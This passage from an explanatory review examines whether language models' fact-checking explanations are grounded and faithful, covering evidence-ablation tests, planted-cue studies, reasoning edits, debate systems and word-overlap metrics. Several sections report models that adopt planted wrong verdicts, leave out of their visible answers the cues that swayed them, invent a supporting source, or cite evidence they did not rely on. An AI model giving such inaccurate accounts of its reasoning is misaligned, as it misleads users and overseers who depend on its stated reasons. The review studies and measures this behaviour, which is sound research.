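The pattern held only partly elsewhere. On the two-paragraph questions, the researchers judged InstructGPT's explanations by hand. When the model explained before answering, 80% of its explanations were grounded and 91% were consistent. When it answered first, 69% were grounded and 82% were consistent.

InstructGPT also copied the form of the demonstrations in every puzzle explanation: B has a certain job, and A does something with B. But when the answer came before the explanation, the content was right about half the time. This is similar to the library problem, except that the facts are wrong instead of irrelevant. It doesn't prove that the demonstrations caused the false content, because nobody swapped them for examples with a different pattern.

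The failures on the two-paragraph questions look more ordinary. When asked how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has, InstructGPT named the right manga but answered 64, a number from a misleading paragraph about another title. In another case, it correctly gave two men's birth dates, in 1835 and 1808, but said the man born in 1835 was older.

### Using a bad explanation as a warning

An ungrounded explanation often came with a wrong answer. InstructGPT answered 62% of the two-paragraph questions correctly when it explained first. Assuming that its answer was right whenever the explanation was grounded, and wrong otherwise, would have been correct 80% of the time. Ye and Durrett therefore used the explanations for calibration, adjusting the model's confidence to better match how often it is right.

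This was easy on the puzzles. A program went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and kept the first one whose explanation used only sentences from the passage. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

The other tasks needed a score. For the two-paragraph questions, the program took each sentence of the explanation and found the paragraph that contained the largest share of its words. The score for the whole explanation was the lowest of these shares, since one unsupported sentence is enough to spoil it. For the sentence pairs, the score was the share of the explanation's words found in the first sentence. A small model then combined the score with the original probabilities:

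adjusted probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

p is the set of probabilities the language model gives to the possible answers, v is the word score, and W and b are numbers fitted to a few labelled examples. Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

With 128 labelled examples, accuracy on the sentence pairs reached 68.5%, compared with 65.4% for a version that adjusted the probabilities without the word score and 59.4% for the unadjusted prompt. The 65.4% figure is the fairer baseline because the unadjusted prompt did not use the extra examples. On the two-paragraph questions, the goal was to answer only the questions on which the model was most confident. The score for this task, which averages accuracy over increasing shares of questions answered, rose from 64.4 to 68.8.

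So a flawed explanation can be useful, at least to a program that decides when to withhold an answer. But matching words is a crude test of truth, and the right and wrong explanations of the manga question differ only in "24" and "64". The method would probably also pass the library explanation, because its facts are all in the evidence. A flawed explanation also becomes a less informative warning as models improve. On the puzzles, when the answer came before the explanation, checking the explanation beat trusting every answer by 35 points for InstructGPT and by 14 for text-davinci-002.

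### Better reasoning or closer resemblance

Developers often add demonstrations and then report that the explanations look more like the human-written ones. One example is *EX-FEVER* (2023), which introduces over 60,000 claims that each draw on two or three linked Wikipedia articles. The human-written explanations are very regular, with roughly one sentence per article. The paper tests GPT-3.5 on 1,000 of the claims, using prompts that don't state the verdict.

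When the prompt included the right articles, GPT-3.5 chose the correct verdict about 48% of the time, whether or not it also had to explain it. Random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Adding one example to the prompt did not change accuracy, but adding three raised it to 59%. The three examples also raised the ROUGE-1 score for word overlap from 52.3 to 60.0 and shortened the explanations from 58 words to 49, closer to the 35 that human annotators wrote on average.

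Copying a regular form would be expected to produce the shorter, closer wording. The 11-point gain in accuracy is harder to explain this way, but it may not come from better reasoning either. Annotators created many of the "not enough info" claims by writing something unrelated to the articles, and the examples may have taught GPT-3.5 what that label means in this dataset. Replacing the examples with others that have the same labels but differently structured explanations would help distinguish these possibilities.

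*EX-FEVER* also compares GPT-3.5 with BART, an older model fine-tuned (trained further) on the human explanations. BART's ROUGE-1 score was 54.9, lower than that of GPT-3.5 with three examples. But GPT-3.5 had the correct articles, while BART had to work from those a search returned, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model explains better.

In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) also had people rate the explanations. They used PUBHEALTH, a collection of 12,243 health claims with explanations by journalists. The evidence for each claim was a GPT-3.5 summary of an article. Five annotators rated the explanations for 52 claims in each setting on seven criteria. Three were whether the explanation added information, left out something important, and allowed the annotator to infer the right verdict. The other four were whether it contradicted itself, contradicted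 the source, repeated itself, or repeated the claim.

Vicuna-13B, a small open model, allows the cleanest comparison because it appears in all three settings with the same task of choosing a verdict and explaining it:

| Vicuna-13B | Verdict macro F1 | ROUGE-L | Met three content criteria | Met all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations (zero-shot) | 47.4 | 16 | 55.8% | 25.0% |
| Seven demonstrations (few-shot) | 54.8 | 17 | 67.3% | 48.1% |
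| Fine-tuned | 70.0 | 27 | 42.3% | 40.4% |
| Journalists' explanations | – | – | 25.0% | 19.2% |

Demonstrations nearly doubled the share of explanations that met every criterion but hardly changed ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the journalists' wording, so they did more than increase the resemblance. Fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L by ten points and gave much better verdicts, but the explanations met the criteria less often. With 52 claims per row, each claim is worth about two points, so the four-claim drop in the last column is weak evidence. The drop in the content column, from 35 claims to 22, is stronger evidence.

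The reason may lie in the journalists' own explanations, half of which were scored as containing information that wasn't in the summary, presumably because reporters use several sources and what they already know. A model trained to write like them may learn to add facts without having done any reporting. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4 explains why a claim that the Obama administration had shut down the Amber Alert programme was false. It kept to the summary when it had no demonstrations, but when given them it added details of how the programme is funded, which weren't in the summary.

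None of the seven criteria measures how good the argument is. With demonstrations, Vicuna's explanations became tidier and more complete and its verdicts improved a little, but it is unclear whether its reasoning improved. The library explanation would fail because its verdict is wrong, but a similar non sequitur that led to the right verdict could pass all seven criteria.

### Asking for reasons after giving the verdict

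Zarharan and colleagues also tried prompts that gave models the correct verdict and asked them to explain it. They conclude that models explain better when the models choose the verdict themselves. When given the verdict, models tended to summarise the whole context, and their explanations averaged 123 words instead of 94.

The support for this is mixed. People rated only two models both with and without the verdict supplied. Fine-tuned Vicuna's explanations met all seven criteria for 25% of claims with the verdict and 40% without it. For GPT-4 without demonstrations, the figures were 37% and 38%, a difference of one claim. On the three content criteria, GPT-4 did better with the verdict (77% against 60%), partly because an explanation can hardly point to the wrong verdict when the prompt gives the right one.

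The prompts that left out the verdict sometimes still revealed it in the summary. The summary for the Amber Alert claim, for example, calls the claim false at the beginning and again at the end. A model asked to judge this claim "for itself" could take its answer from the summary.

Zarharan and colleagues supplied only correct verdicts, so their experiment can't show what a model does with a wrong one. Serafeimidi (2025) tested this in a bachelor's thesis, *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*. The prompts stated that a claim "is considered" true, false or conflicting, then asked for a verdict based solely on the evidence. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, checked 350 numerical claims from PolitiFact with eight styles of prompt.

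A planted "false" had a large effect. In six of the eight styles, GPT-4o-mini answered "false" for 47% to 73% of the claims for which that verdict was wrong, and Llama did so for 38% to 68%. A planted "true" had much less effect, with rates of 8% to 24% in all but one style. These figures include claims that the model would have misjudged anyway, since GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 31% to 45% of claims when no verdict was planted. Serafeimidi doesn't subtract this baseline, but it can hardly account for rates of around 70%.

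Two prompting styles resisted planted verdicts better. One gave the model worked examples. This is slightly odd, because the examples in the template also contain correct planted verdicts, which could teach the model to trust such verdicts. The other style, FOLK, breaks the claim into questions, answers them from the evidence, and then makes a second request for the verdict. Serafeimidi found it the most robust, with a planted "conflicting" succeeding at most 7% of the time. This may be because, in the printed templates, the planted verdict appears only in the first request, not in the second, which produces the verdict and explanation. If so, developers could get much of the benefit by keeping any suggested verdict out of the final prompt.

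A model judge rated how well each explanation matched the evidence, but its scores barely reflected the problem. The averages stayed at about 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5, even for styles in which the explanations adopted the planted "false" for more than half of the claims. In most styles, the averages were within 0.1 of those without a planted verdict. The explanations were presumably fluent and full of details from the evidence, like the library explanation. Larger and newer models may be less likely to adopt a wrong verdict, and the same test would show whether they are.

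### Whether chain of thought is imitation

In *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, Shao and Cheng (2025) argue that a model's reasoning steps are entirely imitation. They describe chain of thought as a constraint, in which an instruction to think step by step makes a model produce text that resembles the worked solutions in its training data. Each step then becomes part of the input for the next, which keeps the model on paths that often end in correct answers. On this view, a model can add three-digit numbers by reproducing the familiar routine of carrying digits, but would fail with an unfamiliar number system whose rules it had to derive.

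Shao and Cheng report no experiments, and their table comparing true reasoning with imitation is hypothetical. Part of their case is also hard to refute, because a sceptic can call any correct solution a very good imitation. But others can test their prediction that models will fail on problems whose structure differs from anything in training.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea. They trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. One operation shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle combines two operations, and the model has to write the intermediate result before the answer.

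The models got everything right on pairings they had seen in training. When training included every pairing except one, they got the first step of the missing pairing right every time, but the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases. After the first step, they seem to have continued with the most similar pairing from training.

Another result bears more directly on explanations. The two operations give the same answer in either order. When models that had learned one order were tested on the other, they gave the right answer every time but never the right steps, so grading only the answers would have given them a perfect score. For APPLE, the answer is CCYRN either way, but the models would have written NCCYR as the intermediate result where the puzzle called for PPLEA.

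Some of the failures are weaker evidence because the hardest tests, where accuracy was 0%, used an operation that had never appeared in training. Nobody could work out what an unknown symbol means without any examples of its use. Zhao and colleagues also found that models quickly learned the missing kind of puzzle when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data. This could mean that the models depend on similar examples or that they nearly had the ability already. The researchers saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but they acknowledge that letter puzzles lack the richness and ambiguity of ordinary language.

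Later experiments found much better transfer. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on puzzles with five operations on strings of symbols. After training on three-step puzzles, the model solved 79% of nine-step ones if it wrote out its steps, and 5% if it had learned to answer directly. In another test, one operation appeared only in single-step examples. The model still solved 67% to 87% of the nine-step puzzles, depending on the operation.

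The two groups' theories differ in what has to be familiar. Zhao and colleagues compare whole problems, including their worked solutions:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × distance + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and the distance measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems. This is only a ceiling, so errors may rise with distance but don't have to. Liang and colleagues look at single steps instead:

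error on the whole task ≤ c × k × (error at step 1 + … + error at the last step)

Here k is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a step, and c doesn't depend on the number of steps. A new chain can still be correct if each step is familiar. The experiments support this only in part. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, a model that solves 99.3% of three-step puzzles should solve about 98% of nine-step ones, but Qwen3-4B solved 79%. Something does get harder away from the training data, though the decline is much smaller than the collapse that Zhao and colleagues found.

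Models can also learn to reason without worked solutions to copy, through outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends only on the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) describes a model that trained on problems needing at most four steps and then handled test sets that included problems needing up to eleven. The training data has to include enough simple problems for this to work.

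Language models now prove hard theorems, with computers checking every step, so it is difficult to argue that they only imitate reasoning. But a model that can reason may still explain a fact-check by filling in a template, especially when the prompt supplies one and the claim looks routine. Readers of a fact-check therefore learn more by asking whether the model reasoned about that particular claim than whether it can reason at all.

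The text that helps a model reach the right answer may also differ from the text that readers see. When Liang and colleagues removed the running record of the current string and the remaining operations from each step, accuracy on seven-step puzzles fell from 85% to 68%. That record is tedious to read, and a fact-checking tool that offers a three-sentence explanation would leave it out.

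## Whether the explanation reflects how the verdict was reached

A model can reach a verdict without using the evidence in its prompt, because the answer may have been in its training data. This probably happened with the claim that one cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. ChatGPT gave the right verdict and invented a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) statement with the same figure for vitamin K but 338% for vitamin A. ChatGPT had no search engine, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues' human annotators needed several questions and a calculation to settle the claim.

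The invented statement is also a poor reason for the verdict, because its figure is 338% and the claim's is 112%. ChatGPT's output even included a note that its figure was higher. The verdict probably had another basis. It may have come from a nutrition table or an article about the claim in the training data, or from an assumption that such exact percentages must have a source. The explanation doesn't show which of these it was.

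A careful reader can at least look for the USDA statement and fail to find it. If ChatGPT had instead received the real USDA table and cited it correctly, the explanation would be grounded, but the verdict might still have come from the model's memory and been the same without the table. This would be harmless unless the model's memory was wrong or out of date.

A language model can judge many claims correctly from memory. On AVeriTeC's supported claims, ChatGPT reached an F1 score of 0.62 without any documents, while the baseline's classifier reached 0.48 with evidence that people had collected. ChatGPT is a much larger model, so the gap isn't due to memory alone.

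*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information passes from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful when it can also go straight from the prompt to the answer. In fact-checking, information can also come from either the supplied documents or the model's memory. Testers usually can't observe these routes directly, so they disturb one and see whether the verdict changes.

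### Removing the evidence

If a verdict depends on certain sentences, removing them should change it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this. A model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict with the numbers of the sentences that justify it. A program deletes those sentences and queries the model again, four times in all. The test uses only claims that the full evidence supports or refutes, so the model should switch to "not enough info" once the relevant sentences are gone.

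A model's explanation often doesn't reflect how it reached its verdict. For example, Llama 3 judged the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the sentence supporting the claim was removed, the model still answered "supported" and cited an unrelated sentence.

The study turns these results into three scores. If a₀ is the share of correct verdicts before any deletion and a₁ to a₄ are the shares after each round, then:

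- immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀
- end-state retention = 1 − a₄/a₀ (despite the name, a high score means that few verdicts survived)
- ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

The table converts the FEVER scores into the underlying percentages, which are easier to read. FEVER is a large collection of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. After the cited evidence is deleted, a lower percentage is better, because a model that still gives its original verdict no longer has that evidence.

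| Model | Correct with all evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. Three of the four models lost more than half of their correct verdicts after one deletion, and Gemini and Qwen lost nearly all of them by the last round. Some verdicts that survived the first round may also have been based on the remaining text, because a Wikipedia article often gives the same fact twice, as the researchers acknowledge. The verdicts that GPT-4o-mini and Llama kept through all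 four rounds are better evidence that models relied on memory. On the scientific and COVID-19 claims, all four models lost over 92% of their initial accuracy by the last round, so reliance on memory may be greatest for facts that are widely repeated online.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the most accurate fact-checker in the table, by half a point, and the one least dependent on its evidence. The low dependence is partly because the training claims all came with sufficient evidence, so the model had no chance to learn to answer "not enough info". But after losing the sentences it cited, it still chose correctly between "supported" and "refuted" 86% of the time, far more often than by guessing. It must have drawn on memory, leftover evidence or clues in the wording of the claims.

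REAL, which stands for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, is the researchers' remedy. The model trains on each claim twice, with the evidence and without it. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

loss = −log P(correct verdict and sentences | claim, all sentences) − log P("not enough info", no sentences | claim, remaining sentences)

Each penalty grows as the model's probability for the desired answer falls. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle a claim, but not every sentence that could settle it, so three other models first voted on which further sentences to count as evidence. Without this step, the "evidence-free" version might still contain evidence.

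REAL nearly eliminated the surviving verdicts, including on three collections the model hadn't trained on. Deng and colleagues write that this did not come at the expense of accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained Llama. Compared with the same training minus the evidence-free examples, however, accuracy fell from 85% to 75% on climate claims and by about two points or less on the other three collections. Some of the lost verdicts may have been correct answers from memory, which a strict fact-checker shouldn't count.

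The study also found that as the prompt contained less evidence, the untrained model's internal state usually drifted towards the state it has when it checks a claim from memory. This is weak support for the theory, because a prompt with little evidence resembles a prompt with none, so some drift is unsurprising whatever the model is doing.

If a model gives the same verdict after sentences are deleted, it didn't need those sentences. If the verdict disappears, the model still may not have used what the sentences said, because it could have learned to check whether a relevant sentence is present and then answer from memory. Such a model would pass all four rounds. To catch it, a tester would have to change what the evidence states, for example by turning the 2018 rise in emissions into a fall, but Deng and colleagues only deleted sentences. Their models also cited sentence numbers instead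 of writing prose. A written explanation could misdescribe how the 2018 figure counted against Griffith's claim, even if the verdict depended on that figure.

### Planting a cue and looking for an admission

Another approach gives the model a bad reason for an answer and checks whether its explanation mentions that reason. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Serafeimidi's planted verdicts were cues of this kind, but a full test measures both how often a model follows a cue and how often its explanation then mentions it.

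Young (2026) describes two earlier studies in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts could sway language models whose chains of thought did not mention the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write long "thinking" text before the answer that users see. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention the cues that had swayed them, and the rate of mention was as low as 25% for some cues.

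Young then tested 12 newer reasoning models with openly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. There were six kinds of cue, including a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the cue suggested. Young searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for words related to the cue:

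| Where the cue appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The visible answer left out the cue in two-thirds of cases, usually after the thinking text had mentioned it. Qwen3.5-27B dropped the cue between thinking and answer in 20% of cases, and Step-3.5-Flash did so in 95%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in none of 819 answers. A professor's opinion appeared in both the thinking text and the answer 59% of the time, while references to a leaked answer key mostly appeared only in the thinking text.

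A fact-checking tool's three-sentence explanation is more comparable to the visible answer than to the longer version. A short answer has little room to describe how a decision was made, so leaving this out isn't necessarily concealment. But a reader who sees only the short version can't know that the longer one gave a different reason.

Keyword searches are a crude way to measure faithfulness. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three detectors on 10,276 of these cases, leaving out one kind of cue. A list of 38 text patterns counted 74.4% of the chains of thought as faithful. Adding a panel of three model judges for the chains that matched no pattern raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the cue was really a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

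For the professor's opinion, the figures were 97.3% with the panel and 53.9% with Claude. *Lie to Me* (2026), the parent study, includes "stanford professor" in its list of patterns, so a chain of thought could dismiss the professor, follow the advice anyway and still pass. The choice of detector also changes which models look honest, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks first out of 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% or 74.8% here, depending on the detector, and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, which also used different prompts and a different version of the model. A published figure of this kind therefore means little unless the detector is also reported.

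*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested the effect of a simple cue, "I think the answer is X," on models that answered with and without reasoning first. After reinforcement learning, the model Tulu followed the suggestion on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered directly and on 1% when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped much less on knowledge questions, lowering the rate from 96% to 65%. The researchers also searched 109 chains of thought in which Tulu or another model, OLMo, had followed the suggestion on a knowledge question, and found no reference to the suggestion in any of them.

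A model can recompute a sum, but it often has nothing to recompute when asked who wrote a book. Fact-checking with good evidence probably falls between these cases, because it can involve both calculation, such as comparing two emissions figures, and interpretation, such as deciding what "succeeded" implies. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work consistent with this, which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

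The cue test catches omissions well and doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it shows only whether an explanation mentions the influence that the tester planted. A model's explanations may always mention professors and still leave out a shortcut it learned from the word "succeeded", and this omission will go unnoticed if nobody tests for it.

### Editing the reasoning

If the explanation comes before the verdict, a tester can alter it and see what happens. Lanham and colleagues introduced the standard edits in 2023, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe four of them. For Griffith's claim, they might look like this:

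- Early answering: cut the reasoning off before it reaches the 2018 rise, and ask for the verdict.
- Adding a mistake: change the rise to a fall, and let the model carry on from there.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning without changing its meaning, and let the model carry on.
- Filler: replace all the reasoning with dots.

If the verdict depends on the reasoning, it should stay the same after paraphrasing and change after the other edits. For a finer measure than whether the verdict changes, Sun and colleagues take the probability of the original answer before the edit and subtract its probability afterward, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

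These edits can show that the verdict depends on the written text, but they are less good at showing that it doesn't. Griffith's evidence is still in the prompt, so a model given "emissions fell in 2018" might use the evidence to correct the mistake and return the original verdict. The test would count this as unfaithful, even though it is good fact-checking. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes cutting the reasoning short, which tests whether the model needs it, from inserting an error, which tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what follows. A model may need its reasoning and still recover from an error in it.

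None of these edits changes the knowledge stored in the model. In a newer test, researchers try to make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the reasoning as faithful. The test works only for knowledge that the reasoning mentions, so it can't find a cause that the model left out.

To check whether these tests measure the same thing, Sun and colleagues trained three small models to do better on one test and looked for improvement on the others. Training for one of the four edits improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second set. If all four measured a single quality, the gains should have carried over far more reliably. Training for the unlearning test raised scores on the other kinds of test more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Still, a reported gain in "faithfulness" on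 one edit may reflect quite a narrow improvement.

### Predicting what the model will do next

An accurate account of how a system works should help people predict its behaviour. Researchers call this simulatability, and measure it by how much an explanation helps a person or another model guess the system's answer:

simulatability = accuracy of guesses with the explanation − accuracy of guesses without it

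The subtraction matters because many answers are easy to guess without the explanation. Fact-checking explanations also often end with the verdict, so anyone who reads "The verdict is conflicting evidence" can predict the verdict perfectly without learning anything about the model.

Changing the input avoids this. The sample explanation for Griffith's claim gives the rise in 2018 as the reason for the verdict. A reader who believes it should predict that the verdict would become "supported" if emissions had fallen in 2018 too. The tester then changes the evidence to match and reruns the model. If the model had learned the shortcut about politicians who "succeeded", it would still output "conflicting evidence", and the explanation would have led the reader to a wrong prediction. Rewording the claim as "the USA has reduced emissions" would also expose the shortcut, because the verdict would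 change even though the meaning barely did.

Only this test, of those described here, could reveal that shortcut without the tester suspecting it beforehand, and only if one of the changes happens to involve it. That takes many changes and some skill in choosing them. An easier, automatic version inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. But most random words won't change a verdict, and mentioning the word doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is right.

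### Testing the tests

These methods are hard to test because nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare the results with. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gets around this by giving models reasons that are known in advance.

They take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and make two altered versions of a model. One treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other, although it is equally fluent and leads to the same answer in both cases. For each version, a good metric should give the matching explanation a higher score than the other one. The share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly is its diagnosticity:

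diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Besides these simple fact-checks, the benchmark has analogies, counting problems and questions that need several reasoning steps. The researchers tested seven metrics on Qwen and Gemma models: the four edits to the reasoning, the random-word test, simulatability and CC-SHAP. CC-SHAP estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and checks whether the two patterns match.

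All seven metrics often failed to beat random guessing. Metrics that give a graded score did better than those that give only yes or no. Part of that difference may come from how ties are scored. A yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same result, and the formula counts a tie as a miss.

This is a serious problem for the field, though perhaps less serious than it sounds. In the main experiments, the researchers altered the models by putting the new "fact" in the prompt, not by changing what the models had stored. A model given "Rihanna is a researcher" may still draw on its stored information that she is a singer, so its real reason for answering "no" is uncertain too. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations to fit the alteration, so the metrics were scoring text that the models might never have produced. Still, a metric should easily tell "researcher" from "lawyer".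 If it can't, it is unlikely to detect that a model has misdescribed how it weighed three emissions figures.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the activity in a model's successive layers into words as the model writes each part of its reasoning. They then train a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. This could reveal causes of a verdict that the written reasoning omits. But the classifier learns from labelled examples, and the labels are only as reliable as the test used to assign them.

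### Debating the explanation

Several fact-checking systems have models criticise one another, which is meant to make their explanations more faithful. The method began with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), in which several copies of a model propose answers and debate until they agree on one. In that paper, the debate at least comes before the final answer and can change it.

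*Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses debate to correct an explanation. GPT-3.5 writes a first version from the claim and the evidence. One debater looks for errors using a list of nine types, such as invented names or conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and another looks for errors without the list. They read each other's comments and revise their own until a judge decides that they agree or the rounds run out. A refiner then rewrites the explanation. The debaters, judge and refiner are all language models.

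A footnote defines faithfulness as "factual consistency between the explanation and the given evidence", which is groundedness. The debaters compare one text with another. This can remove an invented USDA statement, but it can't show whether the verdict came from the evidence. If the refiner tidies a muddled account, the result may be further from what happened inside the model.

Even as evidence of better groundedness, the results are thin. Human raters checked 20 explanations from each method:

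| Method | Explanations without errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 25 |
| Chain of thought | 5% | 42 |
| One model revising its own text | 20% | 32 |
| Debate | 30% | 17 |

With only 20 examples, the difference between 20% and 30% is two explanations. The drop in errors from 25 to 17 is more encouraging, but these counts are also small. Kim and colleagues call the improvement significant, which so small a sample can hardly support. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, gave every method at least 4.7 out of 5, and its scores barely correlated with the human ratings.

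*Program-Guided Refinement with Debate*, by Xue, Liu and colleagues, describes a later system whose design gives better reason to think its explanations are faithful. A model breaks the claim into a short program. Some steps ask questions, others check parts of the claim, and the last combines the results into a verdict. Before the program runs, two debater models criticise it and a third model rewrites it. Because the program produces the verdict, a reader can see from it how the results were combined. A language model still does each check, though, and the program doesn't show whether that model used the documents or its memory.

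Xue and colleagues' "faithfulness" score doesn't measure whether the explanation reflects how the verdict was reached. It comes from FactCC, a classifier that checks whether two texts are consistent, which they use to compare the program with the original claim. The score doesn't involve the evidence, and a program can match a false claim perfectly, so the score doesn't measure groundedness either.

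The reported gains over an earlier system without debate are 42 to 43 percentage points for individual steps and 7 to 8 for whole programs, but the new system used different models from the old one in these comparisons. With the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, scores rose from 18% to 49% for steps but fell from 19% to 7% for whole programs. Both scores rose with a version that the researchers had trained further. The effect of debate on this measure evidently depends on the model.

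The same paper contains a more informative comparison, although it doesn't present it as a test of faithfulness. Xue and colleagues ran the debate system on Qwen2.5-14B with no evidence, with documents from a search, and with the correct evidence. HOVER contains claims that need two to four Wikipedia articles, and FEVEROUS-S contains simpler ones. The figures are macro F1 scores in per cent:

| Evidence supplied | HOVER, 2 articles | HOVER, 3 articles | HOVER, 4 articles | FEVEROUS-S |
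|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| From a search | 53.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 51.9 |
| Correct evidence | 62.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 89.0 |

Verdicts were very slightly worse when the system searched for documents than when it had none, and both sets of scores are close to guessing. The correct evidence helped, especially on FEVEROUS-S, so the system can use the right documents when it has them. The averages don't reveal whether a particular verdict ignored its documents. On these figures, though, a debate that refines the reasoning over search results would be explaining verdicts that the search had not made more accurate.

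## Scoring explanations by word overlap: METEOR and ROUGE

METEOR and ROUGE score an explanation by counting the words it shares with one that a person wrote. This is much easier than testing whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict, which usually requires running the model many times. If the human-written explanation is good, the score measures how closely the model's explanation resembles a good one. It can't measure faithfulness, because a given text gets the same score whichever model wrote it and whatever led to the verdict. It also can't measure usefulness, because no reader is involved.

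### How the two metrics count

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced the metric to compare a computer's summary with human-written ones by counting the units they share. Fact-checking papers usually report three versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

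METEOR comes from research on machine translation, and is more forgiving about wording. As Banerjee and Lavie describe in *METEOR* (2005), a program pairs up the words of the two texts in three rounds:

1. It pairs identical words.
2. Among the words left over, it pairs those with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers".
3. It pairs the remaining words that are synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Any shared sense is enough, even if it is the wrong one in context.

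Each word can have only one partner. The program then calculates precision (P), the share of the generated text's words that have a partner, and recall (R), the share of the reference's words that do. It combines them in a way that gives most of the weight to recall:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

So far, word order hasn't counted. To include it, the program groups the matched words into chunks, which are runs of words that are next to each other and in the same order in both texts. More chunks mean a larger penalty:

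penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

score = F × (1 − penalty)

Suppose the reference explanation is "The evidence shows that emissions fell by 12 percent between 2007 and 2017", which has 13 words. A system writes the same sentence with "rose" instead of "fell". Twelve words match, so P and R are both 12/13, and F is about 0.92. The wrong word splits the matches into two chunks, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/12)³, or about 0.002, which leaves the score at about 0.92.

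The table compares this with some other versions of the sentence, all invented for illustration:

| Generated explanation | Matches | Chunks | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 13 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same sentence with "rose" for "fell" | 12 | 2 | 0.92 |
| "Emissions fell by 12 percent between 2007 and 2017" | 9 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The 13 words shuffled so that no two neighbours stay together | 13 | 13 | 0.50 |
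| "US greenhouse gas output was roughly one eighth lower after a decade" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Reversing the meaning lowers the METEOR score by 0.08, while leaving out "The evidence shows that" lowers it by 0.29. The last sentence is an accurate paraphrase, but it shares no word, stem or synonym with the reference, so it scores lower than gibberish. ROUGE is no better, since the false sentence scores 0.92 on ROUGE-1 and 0.83 on ROUGE-2, and the paraphrase scores 0 on both.

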